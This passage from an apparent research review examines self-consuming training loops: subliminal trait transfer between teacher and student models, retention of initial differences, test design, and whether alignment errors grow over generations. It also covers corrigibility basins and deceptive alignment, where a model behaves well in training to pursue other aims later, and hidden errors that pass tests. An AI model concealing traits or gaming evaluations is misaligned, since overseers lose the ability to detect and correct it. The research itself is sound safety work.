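Most of the small models switched to a single format within their first pass through the problems. Two of them started with similar mixes of formats but ended up favoring different ones. One was trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. It initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62 percent of its solutions and the TinyGSM format for 28 percent, but soon switched mostly to TinyGSM. The other was trained on eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at first, but it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format almost exclusively, and its overall accuracy fell.

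Neither the initial shares nor the initial accuracies would have predicted both outcomes. If each format had a fixed average reward, selection would eventually favour the more accurate one, so the simple theory fails for the second model. The outcome also depended on model size. After pretraining on the same mixture of all three formats, the small model settled on Python functions, while the large one settled on ordinary language, even though that had been its rarest format and less accurate than its Python solutions.

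A model pretrained only on TinyGSM initially mixed two styles of quotation marks around the problem statement in its code, then settled on one during training. The choice has no obvious effect on correctness, so it resembles the tie between A and B in the running example. Reward-based training may have amplified whichever style was more common at the start. Testing that explanation would require a second starting model with the opposite initial preference.

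Zhao, Meterez and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which proceeds in explicit rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers then trained the original base model on the distinct correct ones. After three rounds with small models and two with large ones, the shares of the formats had shifted only modestly. Accuracy was also lower than after ordinary reinforcement learning. For one starting model, it stayed below 45 percent after three rounds, compared with 60 percent after reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that returning to the base model each time slowed the shift. That would be consistent with the theory of learners that share a fixed prior, but three rounds are too few to show a long-run limit.

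### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pass a trait to its successor through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of numbers.
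2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers in the required format.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same base model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often names cats more frequently than before.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher. In their experiments, the teacher's trait mostly failed to transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that a shared base model was necessary.

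Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that idea in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers had control students trained on numbers from a model without the bias. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did, and how much these students gained over their matched controls.

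| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

In this setting, transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model, but it also occurred when they did not. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from the numbers it generated, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

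Other experiments disagree about the importance of a shared base. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in all eight comparisons, students with a separately trained base acquired the trait at least as strongly as students that shared the teacher's base. It attributes the difference from Cloud and colleagues' result to the way the signal travels. But in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), transfer failed for two pairs of models without a compatible ancestor. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), which examines networks that classify digits, the student's accuracy fell from about 50 percent to chance as the teacher moved further from the shared initial weights, although the teacher remained about 95 percent accurate.

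The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer even when they trained all the weights.

Each of these experiments covers a single round. In a chain, each model has to acquire the trait as a student and then transmit it as a teacher. Tang and colleagues found that these abilities develop separately during pretraining, and one version of Pythia was more effective as a teacher than as a student. Compounding the result of one round would therefore poorly predict the result of ten rounds.

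### One trait over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the number exercise for ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples to prefer owls. Each teacher produced 30,000 number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed the filter. This student then produced the data for the next fresh copy.

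Vo and colleagues tracked the owl preference by counting how many answers to 20 questions about choosing an animal mentioned an owl. They also used a probe to measure how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-preferring teachers.

| Generation | Answers that mention an owl | Shift relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
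| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers, so if the preference for owls levelled off above zero, the first teacher would have a permanent effect. If the preference kept falling to zero, the result would match the theory of iterated learning, because every generation starts from the same base. Vo and colleagues conclude that ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference is slowly disappearing or will level off above zero.

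Vo and colleagues chose two of the three main chains because a high share of their teachers' number sequences passed the filter, so these chains also do not represent the average teacher. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, although all eight mentioned owls in every answer. In another chain, so few sequences passed that the preference did not reach the first student. Chance in the first generation can therefore determine whether a trait enters the chain.

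The result also depends on the system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the user's question. Without the usual system prompt, the students in generation 10 mentioned no owls in 180 answers, but the probe detected the shift on every question. Adding a student's shift to the original model's activity made that model mention owls, even without the prompt. A model can therefore score zero on a behavioural measure while it still has the trait.

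### Measuring what remains of the initial gap

The gap between two starting models can be compared across loops by dividing it by its initial value:

retention at generation t = gap at generation t / gap at generation 0

Each gap is the difference between the two starts' average results on the same property. A retention of 1 means the loop preserved the difference, 0 means the difference disappeared, and a value above 1 means it grew.

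In the running example, A's share is 0.6 in Start 1 and 0.2 in Start 2, so the initial gap is 0.4. The table uses the loops from earlier sections, with very large pools wherever a judge selects.

| Loop | Retention after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curation alone | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Curation, 20% shared reference data | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0 |
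| Curation, 1% shared reference data | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Curation, 20% reference data from each start | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Self-judging (m = 2) | 1.82 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Pure drift, average over runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shared reference data contain equal parts of A, B and C. Self-judging gives the highest value because it widens the gap from 0.4 to 1.

Retention can depend strongly on which property is measured. In Vo and colleagues' owl chains, retention after ten generations is 0.21 for owl mentions and about 0.57 for the internal shift. These figures take the original model as the second start and assume that a chain from it would stay at zero.

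Retention is undefined for a property that is the same in both starting models, such as the share of C in the running example, but a gap can still develop in that property. Qwen and Llama started with similar scores on Countdown and ended 30 points apart. Zero retention on one measure therefore does not show that two models have become the same, so an experimenter should record several properties, including some that the starting models were not chosen to differ in. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives another reason to record several, which is that teaching one trait can affect a related trait more than the one being taught.

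### A test with several starts and several runs

A test for dependence on the starting model could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare at least two starting models that perform equally well but differ in some measurable tendency. Brief fine-tuning of the same base, as in Gandhi and colleagues' priming, avoids the many other differences between model families.
2. Run the loop several times from each start, with the same rules and a new random seed each time.
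3. Measure the chosen properties in generation 0 and in every later generation, always with the same questions.
4. For each start, run a control chain that trains on fresh real text, like the one in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*.

The control chains show how much of the gap continued training would remove even without synthetic data. The third step can follow *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), which uses the same 1,000 test questions for every generation, training condition, seed and model size. Choosing the main comparison before the first run, as *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) did, also helps, because with many properties and generations some differences will appear by chance.

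"The same rules" should include the amount of training data. Cloud and colleagues gave every student 10,000 examples, whereas Vo and colleagues used every sequence that passed the filter. Either choice can be reasonable. Fixing the number of examples isolates the effect of their content, while using everything that passes the filter also captures the starting model's effect on the size of the next training set.

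The experimenter must also decide which model to change. In loops that restart from a base model in every generation, changing only the first generator tests whether the initial outputs have a lasting influence, and changing the base tests whether the learner's own biases do. In loops that continue from the latest weights, changing the first model changes both the initial outputs and the learner. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares loops of both kinds.

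Each repeated run needs its own sample of generated data. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used in training. Retraining on one saved dataset would therefore miss most of the variation between runs. *Break Step* (2026) warns of a related error, in which reused sampling seeds make supposedly different runs identical.

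Pure drift shows why a single run from each start is not enough. A's final share is always 0 or 1, so with one run from each start, the measured retention would be 2.5 in 48 percent of experiments, 0 in 44 percent and −2.5 in 8 percent. It would never be the true average of 1. With n runs from each start, the standard error of the gap is

√((0.6 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.8) / n) = √(0.4 / n)

With ten runs from each start, the standard error is 0.2, so the expected gap of 0.4 is two standard errors. If the threshold for detection is also two standard errors, the experiment would miss the effect about half the time. About 20 runs from each start would detect it roughly 80 percent of the time. Loops with less randomness need fewer runs. If the loop instead accumulates data in batches of 100, the expected gap is about eight standard errors with only one run from each start, but the experimenter would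 still need repeated runs to estimate the standard error.

With more than two starts, the experimenter can compare the averages of whole groups of runs. *Nested R̂* (2021) develops this approach for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of statistical simulation that should give the same answer from any starting point. It groups chains that share a starting point but have different random seeds. If each group contains M independent runs, then

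expected variance between group averages = variance due to the start + variance due to chance / M

Under pure drift from Start 1 and Start 2, the start contributes 0.08 and chance contributes 0.20/M. Chance therefore contributes more than the start when M is 1 (0.20), but less when M is 10 (0.02). *Combining longitudinal cohort studies to examine cardiovascular risk factor trajectories* (2025) uses the method with eight starting points and 16 chains from each.

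Evolutionary biologists use a similar design to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* defines history as the genetic differences between populations at the start. *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* explains how to separate these effects by founding several populations from each ancestor and keeping them all in the same environment. Adaptation shifts the average of a trait, while chance makes populations with the same ancestor diverge. If history still matters, the descendants of different ancestors still differ on average. In a self-consuming loop, the starting models correspond to the ancestors, and selection by a judge corresponds to adaptation.

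### Telling slow fading from a lasting difference

In the running example, retention after five generations is similar with curation alone (1.24) and with curation plus 1 percent shared reference data (1.19). After 100 generations, retention is still 1.25 with curation alone but has fallen to 0.63 with the reference data added.

The fraction of the gap that survives each generation is more informative than the size of the gap. If that fraction settles below 1, the gap fades to zero. In the loop with 1 percent reference data, it settles at about 0.993. If the fraction approaches 1, the gap may be levelling off or fading ever more slowly.

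Vo and colleagues' probe data illustrate this ambiguity. The fraction of the shift that survived each generation averaged 0.955 between generations 1 and 5 and 0.985 between generations 5 and 10. The data closely fit a power law in which the remaining shift falls by about 7 percent each time the number of generations doubles. If this trend continued, the shift would approach zero, but at generation 100 it would still be 45 percent of the teacher's.

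Two simple curves pass through the average rates of owl mentions at generations 1 and 10. If the rate falls by a constant fraction each generation, it would be about 2 percent at generation 30, compared with about 13 percent if it follows a power law. Running the chains to generation 30 could distinguish between these forecasts, but a rate of 13 percent might also mean that the rate had permanently stopped falling.

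No finite experiment can rule out very slow fading, so the result is best stated as a minimum half-life for the gap. Suppose retention is between 0.9 and 1.1 after 20 generations. If the gap fades at a constant rate from the beginning, its half-life is at least about 130 generations. A developer who plans ten rounds of training can treat such a gap as practically permanent.

Another check is to vary the amount of data per generation. In a chain of Bayesian learners, the starting model's influence fades faster with smaller datasets, but under pure drift the average retention stays at 1 for any sample size. If less data makes the average gap close sooner, something is probably pulling the loops towards a common endpoint. In a neural network, though, a much smaller dataset may also change what the model can learn, so this check cannot replace a longer run.

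### Applying an intervention and withdrawing it

A loop shows hysteresis if a temporary intervention changes its long-run outcome. To test for this, an experimenter runs the loop until it settles and then makes two copies of its state. One copy continues under the original rules, while the other receives the intervention for a limited time and then returns to those rules. If the two copies still differ long after the intervention ends, and the difference has stopped shrinking, the loop has hysteresis.

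In the running example, suppose each loop starts from Start 1 and settles. Then, for one generation, outputs of B from outside the loop replace 40 percent of the training set. A's share changes as follows.

| Loop | Before | Just after the intervention | Long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation alone | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Curation, 20% shared reference data | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Curation, 20% reference data from Start 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
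| Self-judging (m = 2) | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Pure drift, in a run that settled on A | 1 | 0.60 | 1 in 60% of runs, 0 in 40% |

With curation alone, the new ratio of A to B persists, but shared reference data return the loop to its old state. Under pure drift, the intervention changes the odds of each outcome, so this test also needs repeated runs.

The self-judging loop recovers because A is still its most common output after the intervention. If B replaced 60 percent of the training set instead, A's share would fall to 0.4 and the loop would end up producing only B. A test with a single weak intervention can therefore miss hysteresis. Repeating the test with stronger interventions would reveal the strength at which the loop stops recovering.

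A loop can also depend permanently on its starting model without showing hysteresis. With reference data from Start 1, A's share returns to 0.70 after the intervention, but a loop with reference data from Start 2 ends at 0.23. The temporary intervention doesn't reveal this dependence because it doesn't change the stored reference data.

Gandhi and colleagues' priming resembles part of a hysteresis test because they stopped using the priming examples before reinforcement learning began. The effect of the priming lasted through all 250 steps of reinforcement learning. To show that it was permanent, they would have had to keep training until both the primed and unprimed models stopped changing.

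## Do alignment errors shrink or grow when training is repeated over many generations?

Alignment errors shrink over the generations only if each round removes more error than it adds. Removing an error requires a judge or a source of data that does not share it. A judge descended from the model may well share the error, and people who rate the model's answers may gradually adopt it. There are detailed arguments about whether errors would shrink or grow, but hardly any direct evidence from real models trained over successive generations.

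An alignment error here means behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. Its size is the share of test situations in which that happens.

### Which loop each procedure resembles

Developers can repeat alignment training in several ways, each of which resembles a loop from the earlier sections.

| Procedure | Closest loop | What passes on | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
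| New human ratings in every generation | Curation by a fixed preference | The model's candidate answers, and its weights if training continues from them | Raters' preferences can change |
| Model feedback under a written constitution | External verifier if the grading model is frozen, otherwise self-judging | The grader's reading of the text | Different models can apply the same words differently |
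| A model that grades its successor | Self-judging, one generation late | The older model's standard for a good answer | A model may grade better than it writes |
| A new base model trained on its predecessor's data | Replacement or accumulation, with real text as reference data | Habits in the generated text | Developers filter the text, and its share varies |

When raters compare two of the model's answers, they add a judgement but no new answers. Their ratings therefore can't introduce a kind of answer that the model never produces, or determine how often it shows each of two habits that raters like equally. Unlike ratings, answers that people write themselves would act as reference data.

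A constitution here is a list of written principles that a model uses to compare answers. Models may apply these principles differently over time even if the wording stays fixed. Suppose the principles include honesty and kindness, and the first model accepts flattering half-truths as a fair balance of the two. If each model grades the next, this interpretation can pass to later models. Using the same grader for every generation stops the interpretation from drifting but also preserves the grader's mistakes.

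When a model grades its successor, the first model's preferred answers could persist, as they do in the theory of self-judging. But a real grader can also check facts, so it may reject errors that it would have made itself.

A new base model starts from fresh weights, so it does not inherit traits through its predecessor's weights, but it can still inherit them from its predecessor's text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, some traits passed through generated numbers even between models with different initial weights. Real text in the training mix can counteract such traits only if it contains the relevant behaviour, and ordinary human writing may include few examples of how an AI should respond to correction.

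Models also influence their successors in ways that the theory of self-consuming loops leaves out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems. According to Tom's Hardware, the document reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80 percent of the company's merged production code, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures are self-reported. Anthropic also states that no system can yet design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and that such a system is not inevitable. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts that each version of Claude might eventually build the next without human involvement.

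A model that writes a filter for training examples, or a test that decides whether a new model is ready, can affect its successor even if none of its text enters the training set. The 80 percent figure covers all merged code, so it does not measure how much of Claude's work concerns alignment or how often people correct that work.

### A simple rule for inherited error

Suppose that the first model has an error of 0.30. Each generation passes on a fraction rho of its error, and training adds another 0.01:

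next error = rho · error + 0.01

| Generation | rho = 0.8 | rho = 1 | rho = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

With rho = 0.8, the error approaches 0.05. With the other two values it keeps rising, and for rho = 1.1 the rule no longer applies after ten generations because a share cannot exceed 1. The rule is illustrative and is not based on data about real models.

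Each generation multiplies the gap between two models' errors by rho, so rho also measures how much the outcome depends on the starting model. If a second model starts with an error of 0.10, the initial gap is 0.20. After ten generations, that gap shrinks to about 0.02 with rho = 0.8, stays at 0.20 with rho = 1, and grows to 0.52 with rho = 1.1.

Errors can grow over repeated training even when the starting model's influence fades. For any rho below 1, the long-run error is 0.01/(1 − rho), which is 0.10 for rho = 0.9 and 0.50 for rho = 0.98. An error that starts at 0.30 therefore falls only if rho is below about 0.967.

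### Christiano's basin of attraction

In 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect later generations of corrigible AI systems to correct earlier errors. Corrigible systems help the people who oversee them find and fix their faults. As *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* restates his argument, an AI with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally build successors that share its own preferences, so the distortion would persist or grow. A corrigible AI would instead build successors that share the overseer's preferences. It needs only an approximate idea of those preferences, because it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

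A first model would therefore not need perfect values, only enough corrigibility to be inside a broad basin of attraction. In terms of the loops above, the overseer is an outside anchor because every generation aims at the same external target, rather than at its own current preferences as a self-judging model does.

The simple rule has no basin because its rho is the same for every error. To add one, suppose rho is 0.8 while the error is below 0.35, because the model still helps its overseers, and 1.1 above that level. A model that starts with an error of 0.34 then improves towards 0.05, while one that starts at 0.36 gets steadily worse. The exact starting error within the basin eventually stops mattering, but the side of the boundary on which the first model starts has a permanent effect.

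Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* extends the idea to AIs that do virtually all the work of aligning their successors. Besides being corrigible, the first AI needs the judgement to avoid catastrophic decisions and the ability to do open-ended work that people cannot check well, and each generation has to improve on these qualities. The post expresses fair confidence that such a basin exists, but more worry that it may be very hard to reach.

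The post tentatively estimates that, if the first AI is good, developers with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month, have a greater than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. This estimate mostly sets aside the possibility that the first AI is secretly working against its developers. Staying in the basin could take anywhere from negligible extra research to ten times the effort spent making the AI more capable. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as favouring the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up.

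### Objections to the basin argument

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) expects testing to remove the faults that developers can see but "run out of fuel" before it reaches the main ones. He compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will find leaks, but they need a theory of waves and wear to predict how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years. For an AI, the comparable conditions arise once it has run large research projects, learned from them and redesigned parts of itself. Training makes the problem harder because extra examples can stop a bad behaviour from appearing in tests without removing its cause.

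Representing this objection requires two values of rho, one for errors that tests can detect and one for errors they miss. Suppose the initial error is 0.30, of which tests can detect 0.25 and miss 0.05. The detectable part has a rho of 0.5, the undetectable part has a rho of 1.1, and training adds 0.005 to each part per generation.

| Generation | Detectable error | Undetectable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
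| 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.209 | 0.220 |
| 13 | 0.010 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

The total alignment error falls for four generations and then rises, passing its starting level in the thirteenth. A developer who saw only the test results would not notice that it had started to rise.

In the comments on Gillen's essay, one reader asked why an AI could not notice an emerging problem and report it before losing the motivation to do so. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen, for example if the AI gradually came to know more than its overseer. But he expected many other changes to be too fast for that, since someone who stops endorsing a habit usually realises it at once. The reader replied that people often take a long time to change their habits, and that many lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen thought the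 religious comparison was decent but argued that an AI doing AI research would have far more ways to change itself.

Another reader argued that more capable AIs could do more of the correcting themselves. Gillen thinks greater capability would not remove the important errors, because an AI would keep them even after reflecting on its own goals. He concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail by imagining flaws that could pass every test, and he acknowledges that reasoning this way may exaggerate the risk. Gillen's objection is a good reason to distrust visible improvement, but it does not show that hidden errors grow.

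Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether alignment survives the copying process itself in Christiano's plan for capability amplification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his critique together with Christiano's replies. In the plan, many copies of a modest model work together on tasks too hard for one copy. Training then produces a single model that imitates the group, and copies of this model form the next group.

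Yudkowsky objects that a group of well-meaning agents can carry out a computation that none of them understands, and then their good intentions do not govern the result. He also asks how quickly any guarantee weakens when each model imperfectly imitates a group of imperfect imitations. If the only assurance is that people cannot tell the imitation from the original, the imitation may have any harmful property that people cannot detect.

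Christiano agrees that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, but replies that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. His plan is to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, then combine and train them without introducing any. The imitations could make many mistakes and still be safe, so the relevant rho would be the one for harmful optimisation, not for mistakes in general. He says the necessary tools are hard to develop, including methods that let a stronger overseer inspect a weaker model's reasoning.

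The same plan could weaken the overseer. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that people can apply some of their knowledge only to a task as a whole. An overseer who handles small pieces of tasks may lose that knowledge, and perhaps no longer understand enough to remain corrigible. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, in all but a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires an AI to work out human values. If so, corrigibility is a less convenient first target than Christiano's argument suggests.

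Little evidence is available to settle these disputes. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, but the notes to an interview with him mention no benchmarks, training runs or papers that test the proposal.

### Path dependence within one training run

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asks whether a single training run, rather than repeated training, is path dependent. Similar runs can produce very different models if path dependence is high, depending on what each one learns first, but arrive at essentially the same solution if it is low. Hubinger cites versions of BERT, an early language model, that generalised differently after the same additional training as evidence for high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network seems to learn little of use for a long time and then finds an exact solution. He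 leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

Whether training is path-dependent within a generation doesn't determine what happens over many generations. The learner that counts outputs isn't path-dependent within a generation, because it ignores the order of its training examples, yet its starting model permanently affects the long-run odds. Conversely, every run might be sensitive to its random seed while outside data remove the first model's influence on the chain.

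Path dependence within a run affects when an audit is useful. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argues that a check midway through training predicts the final model better when path dependence is high. When it is low, late changes may make the check obsolete. Hubinger's main concern is a model that behaves well during training so it can pursue other aims later. Behavioural tests during training cannot distinguish such a model from an aligned one, so its error belongs in the undetectable column of the table above.

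### How to measure rho

One chain of models is not enough to measure rho, because its results mix inherited error with new error. A fall in error from 0.30 to 0.25 fits rho = 0.8 with 0.01 of new error, but it also fits rho = 0.5 with 0.10 of new error. A second starting model can distinguish between them. If its error falls from 0.20 to 0.17 under the same rules, the gap between the models has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.08, so rho is 0.8. Developers could create the pair by giving one copy of a model a known fault, then follow both with repeated runs as described in the previous section.

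Checking even a single generation takes many tests. To distinguish a rho of 0.8 from a rho of 1, the developers have to tell a gap of 0.08 from one of 0.10. If they know the initial errors exactly and the two models make mistakes independently, they need to test each model in about 3,300 situations for that difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors. They also need to know the right behaviour in every situation.

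Agreement between a model and a judge descended from it is much cheaper to collect, but it does not measure rho. If both make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, whether the error is 0.08 or 0.94. Independent mistakes do not solve the problem. Suppose that both give yes-or-no answers and that each is wrong with probability e. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

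The rate of agreement is 0.85 when e is 0.08 and 0.89 when e is 0.94, so the pair that is nearly always wrong agrees slightly more often. To measure error, developers need correct answers established without relying on any model in the chain. They would also need to measure different kinds of error separately and repeat the measurements as the models become more capable, since rho may change.

### When the raters change with the model

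Human ratings are a weaker anchor if the models influence the raters. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which a language model learns beliefs from its users and the users learn from the model. They call it lock-in when certain beliefs become dominant and lasting while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. All of them take noisy measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a trust weight of λ_1, and each person gives the AI's belief a trust weight of λ_2. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence again and again. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

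(N − 1) · λ_1 · λ_2

If this product is above 1, the weight of the earliest evidence grows exponentially, so new measurements cannot outweigh it and the group becomes confident in a false value. With 100 people and one AI, trust weights above 0.1 in both directions are enough for this to happen. In simulations, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but approached a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

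By the same calculation, any belief the starting model held would keep a lasting share of the total weight if the product is above 1, and would fade if it is below 1. Lock-in can therefore preserve those beliefs as well as chance errors in the first measurements.

In another simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions. The people discussed four controversial claims from a Reddit forum, and their opinions converged near one extreme on every topic. The simulation involved no retraining. Qiu and colleagues want future versions to show the simulated people new evidence as well as the authority's opinion.

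Data from real users gave mixed results. Qiu and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active 1 percent of users, version changes had a negative effect on all six measures, but only two effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and are not certain why the drops occurred.

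The study covers ordinary users, not people paid to rate answers. If models influence raters in the same way, though, even a weak influence could leave a lasting error. Suppose the model starts with an error of 0.30 and the raters with none. Each generation, training moves the model halfway towards the raters' standard, and the raters move a tenth of the way towards the model. If the raters never changed, the model's error would halve each generation and approach zero. Because the raters do change, both errors approach 0.05, so a sixth of the model's starting error becomes permanent. After three generations, the model's error is 0.066 and the raters' is 0.047, so they almost agree, and further ratings can barely improve the model.

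### What to audit and what to hold fixed

An audit before the first generation should concentrate on faults that later rounds are unlikely to correct. A fault that an outside judge consistently penalises may shrink even if the audit ignores it. A habit that the judge neither rewards nor penalises can persist at its original frequency, and a fault in the judge can spread to every successor. If the first model will also grade later ones, developers should test its grading as thoroughly as its answers. They should also look for good behaviours that the first model rarely or never shows, such as reporting its own mistakes. If every generation restarts from the same base model, that model needs the same audit.

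Developers should measure alignment against at least one standard that is independent of the chain of models, such as test situations for which people have established the right behaviour, or ratings from people with little exposure to the models. They should keep this standard out of training, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular test without improving elsewhere. Comparing later judges with a frozen copy of the first can show whether their standards have changed, but not whether the original standard was right. If groups of users want different things, as in the Alignment Game, developers also have to decide whose standard defines an error.

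If a fixed anchor is wrong, the loop inherits its mistake, as it did with Yi and colleagues' biased verifier. Suppose that the anchor has an error of 0.10 in the same direction as the model's, and that each generation keeps 80 percent of its distance from the anchor:

next error = 0.8 · error + 0.2 · 0.10 + 0.01

The long-run error is 0.15 whatever the first model's error. An initial error of 0.30 falls to about 0.17 after ten generations, while an initial error of 0.02 rises to about 0.14. A stronger pull toward the anchor reduces the buildup of new errors but does not remove the anchor's own error. If each generation keeps only half of its distance from the anchor, the long-run error is 0.12.

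Developers may therefore need to revise the anchor, but the current model is a poor guide for doing so. Its suggestions will not correct a mistake it shares with the anchor, and they could introduce any faults of its own into the standard for every later generation. It is safer to base revisions on cases that people have investigated independently and in which they found the anchor's verdict wrong.
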